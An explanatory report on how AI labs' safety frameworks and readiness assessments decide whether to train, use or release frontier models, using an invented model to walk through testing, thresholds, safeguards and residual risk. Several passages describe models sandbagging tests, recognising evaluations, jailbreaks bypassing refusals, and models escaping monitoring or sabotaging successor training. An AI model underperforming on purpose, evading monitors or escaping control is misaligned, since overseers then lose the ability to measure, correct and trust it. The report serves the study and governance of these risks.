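# Whether AI labs' internal readiness assessments can tell them when to proceed

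## What is an internal readiness assessment?

An internal readiness assessment is the process by which an AI company tests one of its own models for dangerous abilities, reviews the results and decides whether to proceed, add protections or wait. The companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as labs. Each runs its assessments under a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. When a lab releases a model, it reports its tests in a document called a system card.

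The assessments concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models are harder to assess than a nuclear reactor, which has one purpose and whose accident risk engineers can estimate from decades of component failures, because they have no fixed purpose and no such record. The Frontier Model Forum, writing on behalf of the industry, explained in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that developers therefore mostly describe the models' risks in words and rely on expert judgement for the few numbers they use.

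Many of the abilities that make these models valuable are dual-use, meaning they can also serve harmful ends. Knowledge of biology that speeds up drug discovery could help someone make a biological weapon. Skill at finding software flaws helps both defenders and attackers. Most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that acts autonomously or automates AI research itself. Anthropic (2023), the first of these policies, focused on harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and left problems such as bias and misinformation to the company's other work.

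A lab has to decide whether to proceed while it is training a model, when it first uses the model inside the company, and when it releases the model to the public. Release puts the model within reach of anyone who wants to misuse it, but some risks, as Anthropic noted, arise from merely possessing a powerful model. A thief could copy the weights, the file of numbers that training produces, and run the model without its protections. A model might also escape its developers' control during internal deployment, when a company uses the model for its own work, often before public release.

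The answer can depend on whether the lab wants to develop, use or release the model. OpenAI's first framework (2023) graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk was medium or below once protections were in place, but could keep developing a model whose risk was high. Internal use also needs its own check. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by METR, a research non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, describes a developer that cannot stop users, including its own staff, from getting a model's help with bioweapons. That developer would have to avoid using the model internally as well as releasing it.

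### The chain of inference

Every decision to proceed with a potentially dangerous model depends on four claims. The first is that the tests show what the model can do. The second is that the capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the lab's framework requires stronger protection, correctly describes what would be dangerous. The third is that safeguards such as refusals, monitoring, access limits and security reduce the chance of harm. The fourth is that the residual risk, which remains once the safeguards are in place, is acceptable.

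An invented model, Larch, shows how a lab moves along this chain. The lab begins with biology, and Larch answers written questions about laboratory work better than most specialists do. Answering questions is much easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so a low score would have been reassuring, but a high score does little to show whether Larch could give that guidance. The lab therefore runs an uplift trial, an experiment that compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a stand-in for it, with and without the model. Sixty science students attempt a harmless procedure that resembles one step in producing a pathogen. Nine of the thirty who have Larch's help finish, compared with four of the thirty who don't.

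Those figures are informative only if the testers saw the best that Larch can do. Getting a model to show the most it can do in a test, called elicitation, takes skill and time. Better prompts, further training or extra tools might have raised the nine successes to twenty. Larch might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. This is more of a concern the better a model can tell a test from ordinary use, an ability called evaluation awareness. Tests can also overstate a model's ability if it has memorised the answers from its training data and lacks the wider skill.

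The lab now compares the result with its threshold. Suppose it uses the illustrative threshold that Holden Karnofsky proposed in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A model crosses it by giving a malicious person a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Nobody can test this directly, because that would mean making the weapon. The lab has to infer what a terrorist could do with a real pathogen from what students did with a harmless stand-in, and its evidence is a five-person difference that chance alone could easily produce.

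The lab's scientists cannot rule out that Larch has crossed the threshold, so the lab chooses to treat it as crossed. To rule it out, they would have to show by testing that Larch is below the threshold. This rule is cautious, but it covers only dangers for which someone has written a threshold. If Larch's main danger were an attack that no threshold describes, the lab could measure its biology capabilities perfectly and still reach the wrong verdict.

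So the lab builds safeguards. It trains Larch to refuse requests for help with weapons, adds software that screens conversations, limits some functions to vetted customers and tightens security around the weights. A red team, which attacks these protections to test them, finds two jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request that get around the refusals. Engineers fix both, and the team finds no more in another week of trying. This is evidence only about what one team could find in one week, and real attackers have longer. Anyone who stole the weights could also train the refusals away.

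Someone must then judge whether the residual risk is acceptable. The lab may set out its reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The judgment depends on the point of comparison as well as the evidence. Suppose a rival already sells a model as capable as Larch, with weaker protections. The rival's model does not change how risky Larch is against a fixed baseline, such as the tools people had in 2023. But if the lab counts only marginal risk, the risk that Larch adds to what is already available, Larch's risk is rather low.

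The Frontier Model Forum saw drawbacks in both approaches. A fixed standard can hold back a careful developer while others go ahead, and a marginal one can lead to "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk but none exceeds a limit. Anthropic addressed this in its first policy, in 2023, by excluding other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom.

After the assessment, the lab might continue training Larch because it trusts its own security, and let staff use the model under monitoring. It might also postpone the public release until the safeguards have withstood a longer attack.

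A mistake in any of the four claims can make the verdict wrong. If the lab had a 90 percent chance of getting each claim right, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right only about 66 percent of the time (0.9⁴). The errors are probably not independent, because a model that recognises tests could look weak when the lab measures its abilities and well behaved when the lab tests its safeguards. Once a lab judges that a model falls below a threshold, the framework no longer requires the stronger safeguards or the judgement of residual risk that goes with them, so there may be no later check to catch an underestimate of the model's abilities.

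### Where the frameworks came from

The idea behind the frameworks, which dates from 2023, is that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place and will delay deployment or development, if necessary, until it does. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, later called it "if-then commitments". Much of its appeal was political. Karnofsky argued that people who expected dangerous AI within a few years and people who doubted it would ever come could sign the same commitment, because it would require little beyond testing unless the capability appeared. METR, then called ARC Evals, had made a similar case in September 2023. It wanted a developer to state its limits, the protections it needed, its testing methods, its readiness to pause, and how others could hold it to these commitments.

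Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the approach. It based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that the US government sets for work with dangerous pathogens. The policy required stricter protections for models with more dangerous abilities, and Anthropic promised to pause training if the protections fell behind. In its announcement, Anthropic (2023) likened the policy to the testing that cars and aircraft undergo before they go on sale, but it conceded in the policy itself that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today".

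In autumn 2023, after joining other labs in a set of voluntary safety commitments, OpenAI formed a team to track catastrophic risks and introduced it in *Frontier risk and preparedness*. The team's beta Preparedness Framework followed on 18 December 2023. Its central thesis was that safety required science-based determinations of "when and how it is safe to proceed". The purpose of a readiness assessment is to make those determinations.

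Google DeepMind also published a framework on 17 May 2024. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to play a part in severe harm, and "early warning" tests meant to give notice before a model reaches one. Four days later, sixteen companies from the United States, China, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish frameworks before the next summit, in early 2025. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below the thresholds (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul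 Summit 2024*, 2024).

The practice spread unevenly. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and California law now requires large developers to have one. Only nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Several Seoul signatories, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published a framework when METR compiled its list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

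### Knowing and heeding

The question of whether an internal assessment can tell a lab when to proceed covers both whether the assessment can find the right answer and whether the lab will act on it. METR distinguished the two from the start. It hoped that a developer's adoption of a policy would be a reliable sign that the developer would both identify the point of danger and react appropriately.

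Even sympathetic writers make only modest claims about what these assessments can establish. Karnofsky thought it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely, and the labs' own reports have since supported this view. In February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling the threshold out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments that were more subjective than it would like. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, the highest level in its framework, in its forthcoming model Astra.

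An assessment can be useful without producing certainty. If it cannot rule out a danger, a lab can still act on that result, provided it responds as it would if the danger were confirmed. But the less the tests can exclude, the more often this rule requires a lab to add safeguards or delay because of a danger that may not exist, and the more the outcome depends on the lab's willingness to do so.

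There are reasons to question that willingness. Karnofsky warned against expecting voluntary commitments to stop companies, in the long run, from racing toward large commercial opportunities. METR's original proposal allowed a developer to continue if the risks from its rivals seemed unacceptably high and it had exhausted other ways to prevent them, so long as it told its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks, with a median score of about 18 percent, and found the commitments too vague to predict confidently what a company would do or to establish clearly afterwards that it had kept its promises.

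What a lab learns from an assessment and its willingness to act on the result affect each other, because the lab designs the test it must obey. When Anthropic's first policy came out, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged "a temptation to make the tests too easy" at a company that both releases models and checks their safety (VentureBeat, *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks*). A lab that gave in to it could put less effort into elicitation, get a lower score and proceed without defying its own findings or violating its framework.

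## What do the main frameworks require before a lab may proceed?

The frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind differ in what the company must do if a dangerous model's safeguards aren't ready. Larch, the invented model whose testers could not rule out that it would help a novice make a biological weapon, would go through a different release process at each company.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

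The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI tracks an ability only if it can measure it and sees a plausible way it could lead to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy, and it must be impossible to cause in the same way without frontier AI.

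These criteria exclude political persuasion, which OpenAI handles through its usage rules. They also exclude nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI moved to a list of "research categories" that it studies without setting thresholds, partly because nobody can fully investigate nuclear weapons without access to classified information.

OpenAI's framework sets two levels for each tracked category. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels of its 2023 framework because they had played no practical part in its work.

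| Category | High | Critical | What High requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful vulnerabilities automatically | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a goal | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use |
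| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running | Security controls |

A model is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. OpenAI requires protection against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model it rates High in cyber capability, because such a model might break out of the systems that confine and monitor it.

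The framework covers Larch because OpenAI plans to release it. It also covers some systems used only inside the company, chiefly agents that carry out tasks by themselves, if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. OpenAI first runs a set of automated tests on Larch. For each test, it has chosen in advance a score that would suggest the model may have reached a threshold. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee. The group can conclude that Larch has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for a deeper study such as a laboratory trial. It cannot rule out High capability in biology, so it treats Larch as High.

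Staff then write a Safeguards Report that sets out each way Larch could lead to severe harm, the safeguards that address it, the evidence that they work, and the risk that remains. If the threat is a malicious user, OpenAI might argue that Larch reliably refuses to help, that monitoring would catch the user in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. The committee can recommend release, ask for more evidence or propose stricter conditions. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

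Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI promised stronger requirements for meeting this standard when it announced the framework's second version in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), but the framework doesn't define the standard numerically. OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse existing safeguards, so a later model may need little new work.

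High capability therefore matters mainly at release, although the security controls apply earlier. So before Larch is released, the framework requires no safeguard specifically to stop OpenAI's own staff from using the model to get help with a biological weapon. METR's 2023 example would have ruled out internal use too.

A Critical model requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. In all three categories, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, pointed out that no such standard existed in April 2025. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level.

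The halt is also easier to lift than it sounds. OpenAI can end it by specifying adequate safeguards, which partly means writing them down. Another clause requires safeguards that reduce the risk sufficiently during development, but OpenAI itself judges whether they do. Under the framework, the committee should keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The first test of these rules came in August 2026 with Astra, the model for which OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI paused the internal activities that did not yet meet its new security requirements and let others continue. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it confirmed that Astra was its first Critical model.

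By then OpenAI had decided that its framework was out of date. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company was rewriting it because models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December, so the 2025 text still seems to be in force.

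In the meantime, OpenAI has added rules for training that go well beyond that text. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and all evaluations, if they involve tools and a model at least as capable as OpenAI's earlier Sol. For Astra, the monitoring extends to every use of the model with tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

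In September, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to codify the practice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to external release. Both documents suggest that OpenAI's next framework will put more weight on training than the 2025 one does.

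OpenAI's companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It covers risks on a much smaller scale, including a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

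The companion document sorts abilities into three tiers. Its upper two tiers for biology and cybersecurity repeat the High and Critical definitions almost word for word, but it does not repeat the order to halt development. If the residual risk is too high, OpenAI won't deploy the model without further safeguards, and if the risk is acceptable, it may approve continued development and internal use. The document sets no tiers for manipulation because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may work better than tests before it.

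### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's pause rule used to be broader than OpenAI's. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if protections fell behind, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this promise stayed in the policy through version 2.2. Anthropic dropped it in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones might take the lead.

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic calls the industry measures recommendations and writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

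The policy sets four thresholds. One covers known chemical and biological weapons, and another covers new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to sabotage important work, such as the training of their successors. The fourth covers AI that can automate research or dramatically accelerate it.

The threshold for known biological weapons would apply to Larch. Anthropic's own plan at that level is to keep at least its current protections, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These include software that blocks dangerous conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find jailbreaks, and security controls. The industry recommendation is that a developer make a strong argument that neither using the model nor stealing it would make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard too,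 but doesn't guarantee it.

The gap between Anthropic's plan and the industry recommendation widens at the higher thresholds. If Larch could stand in for the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic would extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and advise policymakers on the most worrying threats. The industry recommendation is for protection that even a well-funded team would be unlikely to defeat, which would probably mean security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, an American research institute.

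#### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic's main obligation is to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Anthropic must describe the threats, the evidence about the models, the protections and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. If the overall risk from the industry's AI is high and Anthropic partly justifies its decision by citing rivals, it must also analyse those rivals.

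Anthropic does not have to complete a Risk Report before releasing each model. If Larch comes out between two reports, Anthropic publishes a separate analysis only if Larch is significantly more capable than the models whose risks it has already analysed in public. If Anthropic concludes that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, and staff may have been using the model for weeks by then. The policy makes a senior employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions, but it sets no fixed level of risk at which the officer must refuse approval.

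The chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rests on eight claims. Two of these are that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. A reader who doubts the conclusion can see which claim to dispute. Anthropic must also keep to the protections it describes or report any departures from them.

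Anthropic's separate Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public goals for better protection. Anthropic grades itself against these goals and calls them "not hard commitments". In February 2026, for instance, it aimed to have by 1 January 2027 an internal method for finding jailbreaks that would match or beat all the participants in its reward programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it reached the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with several months of results from outsiders. In its October roadmap, Anthropic also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reported.

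#### When Anthropic must delay

Anthropic must still delay in some cases, but only for "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross the threshold for automated research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI abilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because of automation.

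Anthropic illustrates the doubling with computing power. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and their methods become three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress at double the rate would mean an 81-fold gain in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't be enough, because twice the effort doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress.

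The July revision narrowed this part of the test. Anthropic does not count the threshold as crossed if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress decline, leaving the overall pace unchanged. It said the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize". A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research and stay below the threshold, so long as its models could not completely replace the research staff.

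Once a model is highly capable, Anthropic must delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it must delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

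Neither duty applies in a close race where even one rival has weak protections. Anthropic thinks stopping alone would do the least good in that situation, but the risk could also be very high, so it seeks rules for everyone. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes laws on risk assessment, auditing and the speed of AI development.

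According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Anthropic did not think that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had crossed the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR had found it plausible that Anthropic's July models were already past what METR called an early warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

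Meeting the threshold calls for the company's planned measures and outside review of the Risk Reports, but does not by itself stop the company from proceeding. The measures include ambitious security research, alignment tests of its models, and logs of all critical AI development work, which other AI systems search for signs of sabotage.

Anthropic promises in its policy to "strongly consider" pausing even where it has no duty to do so. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

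### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

The third version of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, sets Critical Capability Levels for CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration or automation of AI research. Its approach to misalignment is more exploratory and is based on whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control.

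Larch would reach the CBRN level if it helped people with low to medium resources enough that they could cause severe additional harm. Early warning tests are supposed to flag the model before it reaches that level. Once it does, Google DeepMind has to write a safety case, and an internal governance body must find the case adequate before the company releases the model. For the AI research levels, the company also has to write a safety case for large-scale internal use.

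The framework matches each capability level with a security level for the model's weights, using RAND's scale. It recommends RAND's second level for misuse risks such as Larch's, and the third or fourth for models that accelerate or automate AI research. It recommends these levels for the whole field as well as for Google, because strong security at one company achieves less if a thief can take a similar model from another.

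In 2026, Google DeepMind reportedly added an earlier warning tier below the Critical Capability Levels. The extra notice could help because a lab that starts building safeguards only when a model reaches a critical level may not finish them before the planned release.

### How the three compare

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 (April 2025); rewrite announced | 3.4 (July 2026) | 3 (September 2025); reportedly updated in 2026 |
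| Risk areas | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Known and new chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research; misalignment (exploratory) |
| Trigger | High or Critical capability | Four thresholds, plus a regular reporting schedule | Critical Capability Levels, with early warning tests |
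| Required action | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Anthropic's own planned protections and a public account of risks and benefits | A safety case that an internal body finds adequate |
| Stages covered | High: mainly release, with security controls earlier. Critical: development onwards | Release and some internal use; duties to delay can also cover development | External release; also large-scale internal use for AI research levels |
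| Is a halt ever mandatory? | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | A delay, but only for highly capable models and under certain conditions about rivals | Release must wait for an adequate safety case; no fixed rule to stop training |

A framework with a stricter response can have a less sensitive trigger. OpenAI must halt development if AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is only a doubling of the pace. The baselines differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a lab would probably reach Anthropic's threshold well before OpenAI's. Anthropic would then have to carry out its planned measures, but could usually keep developing the model. OpenAI's rule is stricter, but the danger might be much further advanced by the time it applied. OpenAI also has another trigger, a research agent of superhuman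 ability, which could come sooner.

The choice of risk areas can matter just as much. If Larch learned to break into well-defended computer systems without human help, OpenAI would classify it as Critical and have to halt development. Google DeepMind would probably need a safety case covering cyberattacks before releasing it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has four thresholds, but none is about cyberattacks, so no level of hacking ability would trigger a particular protection under that policy. Anthropic's Risk Reports can cover threats beyond those four, and its other policies may restrict such a model.

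The frameworks that other large developers published in 2025 set different conditions. Meta's says it will stop development if a model would uniquely enable a specific catastrophe, such as a major cyberattack, and Meta can't reduce the risk. Microsoft also promises to pause development and deployment when it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, while Amazon mainly promises not to deploy a model that exceeds a critical threshold unless appropriate safeguards are in place. xAI is unusual in setting numerical limits. Its models must answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in its tests and lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Outsiders can check these figures more easily than a promise to reduce risk sufficiently, but a model could meet both limits and still be dangerous in ways that neither test measures.

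## How does a lab decide that a model has crossed a threshold?

Labs describe their capability thresholds in words, so staff have to judge whether numerical test results meet them. OpenAI's High threshold in biology, for example, concerns meaningful help to people with basic technical training, and no test gives a score for meaningful help. Staff have to choose which tasks to use as proxies for the danger, what result would worry them, and what to conclude when the results disagree.

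### From words to scores

A lab usually starts with a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm and what they would have to do. The lab's staff then pick out the steps at which an unaided person would probably fail and build harmless tasks, called proxies, that need the same skills. If they expect a novice to get stuck growing cells, the proxy might be a set of written questions about why a cell culture has died, or an afternoon of practical work in a teaching laboratory. Every proxy leaves out some part of the real task. Written questions don't test manual skill, and a teaching laboratory removes the need for secrecy, the difficulty of buying materials and most of the danger to the person doing the work.

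Labs tend to start with automated benchmarks because they can run them quickly and compare the scores with those of earlier models. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks. But once models get nearly everything right on a benchmark, it is saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish a capable model from a far more capable one.

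Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 for harmful manipulation, a danger outside the four thresholds of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual training to refuse, run an influence campaign. The score fell in the range that Anthropic associated with its Tier 2 manipulation threshold, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both reasons are sound, but Anthropic knew before the test that the targets were simulated. A lab should be reluctant to set aside a high score if it would have accepted a low one as reassurance.

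Uplift trials and expert probing take longer and come closer to testing the real danger. In expert probing, specialists question the model at length and judge whether its answers would get a project past the obstacles that usually stop such projects. METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 drew on benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of Anthropic's staff. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. In one of them, the model had to carry out open-ended research and write a report on it.

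The last step is to judge all of this together, often by comparing the model with earlier ones. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model did not cross the threshold for automated AI research. It noted that Opus 5's research abilities were comparable to the earlier Mythos 5's, and that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for Anthropic's research staff. Comparison saves a lot of work, but if Anthropic was wrong about the earlier model, it will probably repeat the mistake with the later one.

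### Why labs so often "cannot rule it out"

A lab can conclude that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if the model fails at something the dangerous task requires, and that it has if experts watch it do something very close to that task. Frontier models increasingly fall between these cases. They pass the tests that are quick to run, and a test hard enough to expose their limits can take longer to build than the lab wants to wait.

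METR (2026) met this difficulty in June, when it ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests. It also sometimes misread subtle instructions, and in a more open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. METR did not have enough hard tasks to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. It still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The mistakes it saw and the general trend made that conclusion reasonable, but a failed test would have supported a stronger one.

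When the results are inconclusive, a lab can wait for better evidence or treat the threshold as crossed. Anthropic treated its biology threshold as crossed in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for Astra's cyber abilities in August 2026.

The argument for doing so is partly about costs. Suppose the model has a probability *p* of being over the threshold. If it is over, safeguards would prevent a loss *L*, and they cost *C* either way. The safeguards are worth having if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. If *p* is one in ten, the loss they prevent has to be more than ten times their cost. The loss from a weapon that could kill thousands of people would easily meet that condition.

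The rule also affects a lab's incentive to test well. A lab with poor tests can proceed quickly if a model counts as safe until someone proves it dangerous. If the lab must instead rule out the danger, poor tests leave it having to use expensive safeguards, which gives it a reason to improve the tests.

Critics can reply that ignorance triggers the rule as much as danger does. If testing fails to keep up, every new model will eventually count as over every threshold, and the thresholds will no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones. The safeguards also hinder ordinary biologists, because software that blocks dangerous conversations blocks some legitimate ones too. A lab that has already accepted the safeguards also has less reason to pay for the trial that would settle the question.

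I expect the rule to work best where the safeguards already exist and cost little compared with the harm. It is much harder to follow when the required response is to stop development, since a lab would then have to halt because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic has since moved away from that approach. According to *Section 2*, part of an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the third version of Anthropic's policy puts less emphasis on ruling thresholds in or out and more on assessing overall risk. An overall assessment can consider more evidence, but the lab now weighs uncertainty alongside other considerations instead of treating it as a default trigger for protection.

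### A biology trial and its verdict

Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4 show how a trial can inform a lab's decision about a threshold. According to the model's May 2025 system card, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet. A second could also use the smaller Sonnet 4, and a third could also use Opus 4, both without safeguards. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet group scored 25 percent on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42 percent and the Opus 4 group 63 percent.

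Opus 4 raised scores in the trial by a factor of about 2.5, but that does not mean the model would make an attack 2.5 times as likely. A plan that scores 63 percent may contain one mistake that would stop the whole project, and even a perfect plan leaves the laboratory work to do. Anthropic had clearly ruled out the threshold for every earlier model. After considering the trial alongside its other biology tests, it decided that it could not do so for Opus 4, though it did not conclude that the model had crossed the threshold. It released Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections and Sonnet 4 under its ordinary ones.

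In a larger and more recent laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from language models. The participants attempted tasks that together model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. Four people with AI help completed the workflow (about 5 percent), compared with five without it (nearly 7 percent).

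The results on individual tasks were less reassuring. The people with AI help did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded compared with 55 percent of the others. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

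A lab that would worry about a doubling of success could not tell from that range whether one had occurred. The trial's results also appeared in early 2026 and concerned models from the middle of 2025, so the labs had better ones by then. When Anthropic introduced the third version of its policy that February, it acknowledged much the same problem. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial that Anthropic had supported didn't settle the question either.

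Anthropic keeps its ASL-3 protections against known weapons, so the harder decision now is whether a model has crossed the threshold for new ones. *Overview*, in the summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic placed the model below this threshold because it lacked open-ended scientific reasoning and was poor at sorting good hypotheses from bad. Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1. A trial with novices would be of little use because the threshold concerns whether a model can replace rare experts, and the lab needs such experts to judge the model's answers.

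### AI that speeds up AI research

OpenAI's Critical level for AI research requires a fivefold speed-up in progress sustained for several months, while Anthropic's threshold requires progress only to double in pace. As an example of the fivefold pace, OpenAI's framework describes making an improvement like the one from o1 to its successor o3 in four weeks.

Six months at five times the old rate would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the old rate, on top of any progress made while the pace was rising. OpenAI doesn't define how many months count as "several" or how to decide that two improvements are equivalent. It also gives no benchmark or method of measurement for its alternative trigger, a superhuman research agent.

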